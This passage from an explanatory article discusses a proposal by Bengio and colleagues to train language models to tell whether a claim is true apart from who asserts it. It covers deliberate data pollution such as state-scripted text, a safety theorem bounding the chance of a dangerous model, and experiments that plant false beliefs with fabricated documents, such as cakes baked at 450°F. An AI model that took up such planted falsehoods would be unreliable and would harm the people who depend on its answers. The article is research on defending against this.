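The last column is the product of the previous two, rescaled to total 100% apart from rounding. The model calculates that the reports are probably copies and that the claim has a 45% chance of being true. Treating the reports as independent would have given 87%. The model can still predict that people will write X without giving X a high probability.

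### Would the hidden variable mean truth?

Bengio and colleagues prove some of their results from premises that they support with informal arguments. The most important premise is that hidden facts usually explain the data better than the mere existence of opinions does. For example, one fact about a chemical can account for both reports in many languages and laboratory measurements. An explanation based only on what people say has to account for each report separately.

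This is persuasive for the shape of the Earth, where a false claim conflicts with a huge number of observations, but less so for a popular myth that few people have tested. For such a myth, "many people believe X" is also a compact explanation, and Krestnikov's results suggest that models learn consistent falsehoods about as readily as truths.

Nobody specifies what the model's hidden variable means, either. It might come to represent "educated people say X" rather than "X is true", an ambiguity that also affects truth probes. Bengio and colleagues reply that the variable has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements together, which leaves less room for another meaning. They want developers to test this, for example by comparing the model's answers about whether X is true with its answers about whether someone would say X.

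Training requires the model to give a probability for "X is true" whenever someone asserts X, so it gets practice in every field. This is the reply to the further objection that the model would see few plain facts outside the formal sciences, because nearly all text there consists of people saying things. The training ensures that the model gives an answer, but not that the answer is well founded.

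Some sentences, such as "Red is the best color," have no agreed truth value and would enter the data only as something a person said. The paper does not promise that the model would discover moral truths, and rewriting the data would not correct bias in how it was selected.

Deliberate pollution is harder to handle. The rewriting step relies on information about the author, site and date, but most of the Chinese state-scripted text that Waight and colleagues traced had spread to other sites, so a record would often name the site that republished the text instead of its origin. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting step must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm. Their analysis also assumes that nobody has selected the data to steer the model's conclusions.

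The paper's safety theorem doesn't fill this gap. It concerns models that would cause serious harm by systematically underestimating danger, and it limits the chance that training produces one:

$$P(\text{dangerous model}) \le C \times R$$

Among models with similar training losses, $R$ is the largest share that would be dangerous if the models were picked at random, and $C$ is how many times more common training could make the dangerous ones. If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous model would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that both numbers should be small but doesn't measure them for a real system. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by poor data, such as believing a widely repeated falsehood.

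Source labels alone are not enough to stop current models from repeating unreliable claims. In the SMeL Test, every document had a label, but o3 still repeated claims that appeared only in fan fiction. The new proposal would make the distinction part of training, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could start by further training an existing language model on rewritten data.

Slocum and colleagues' false documents would be good material for testing this. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the documents about baking cakes at 450°F as they are, and another on versions that attribute each claim to a particular page. If the second copy still recommended 450°F, attribution would not have been enough to stop it from adopting the claim.
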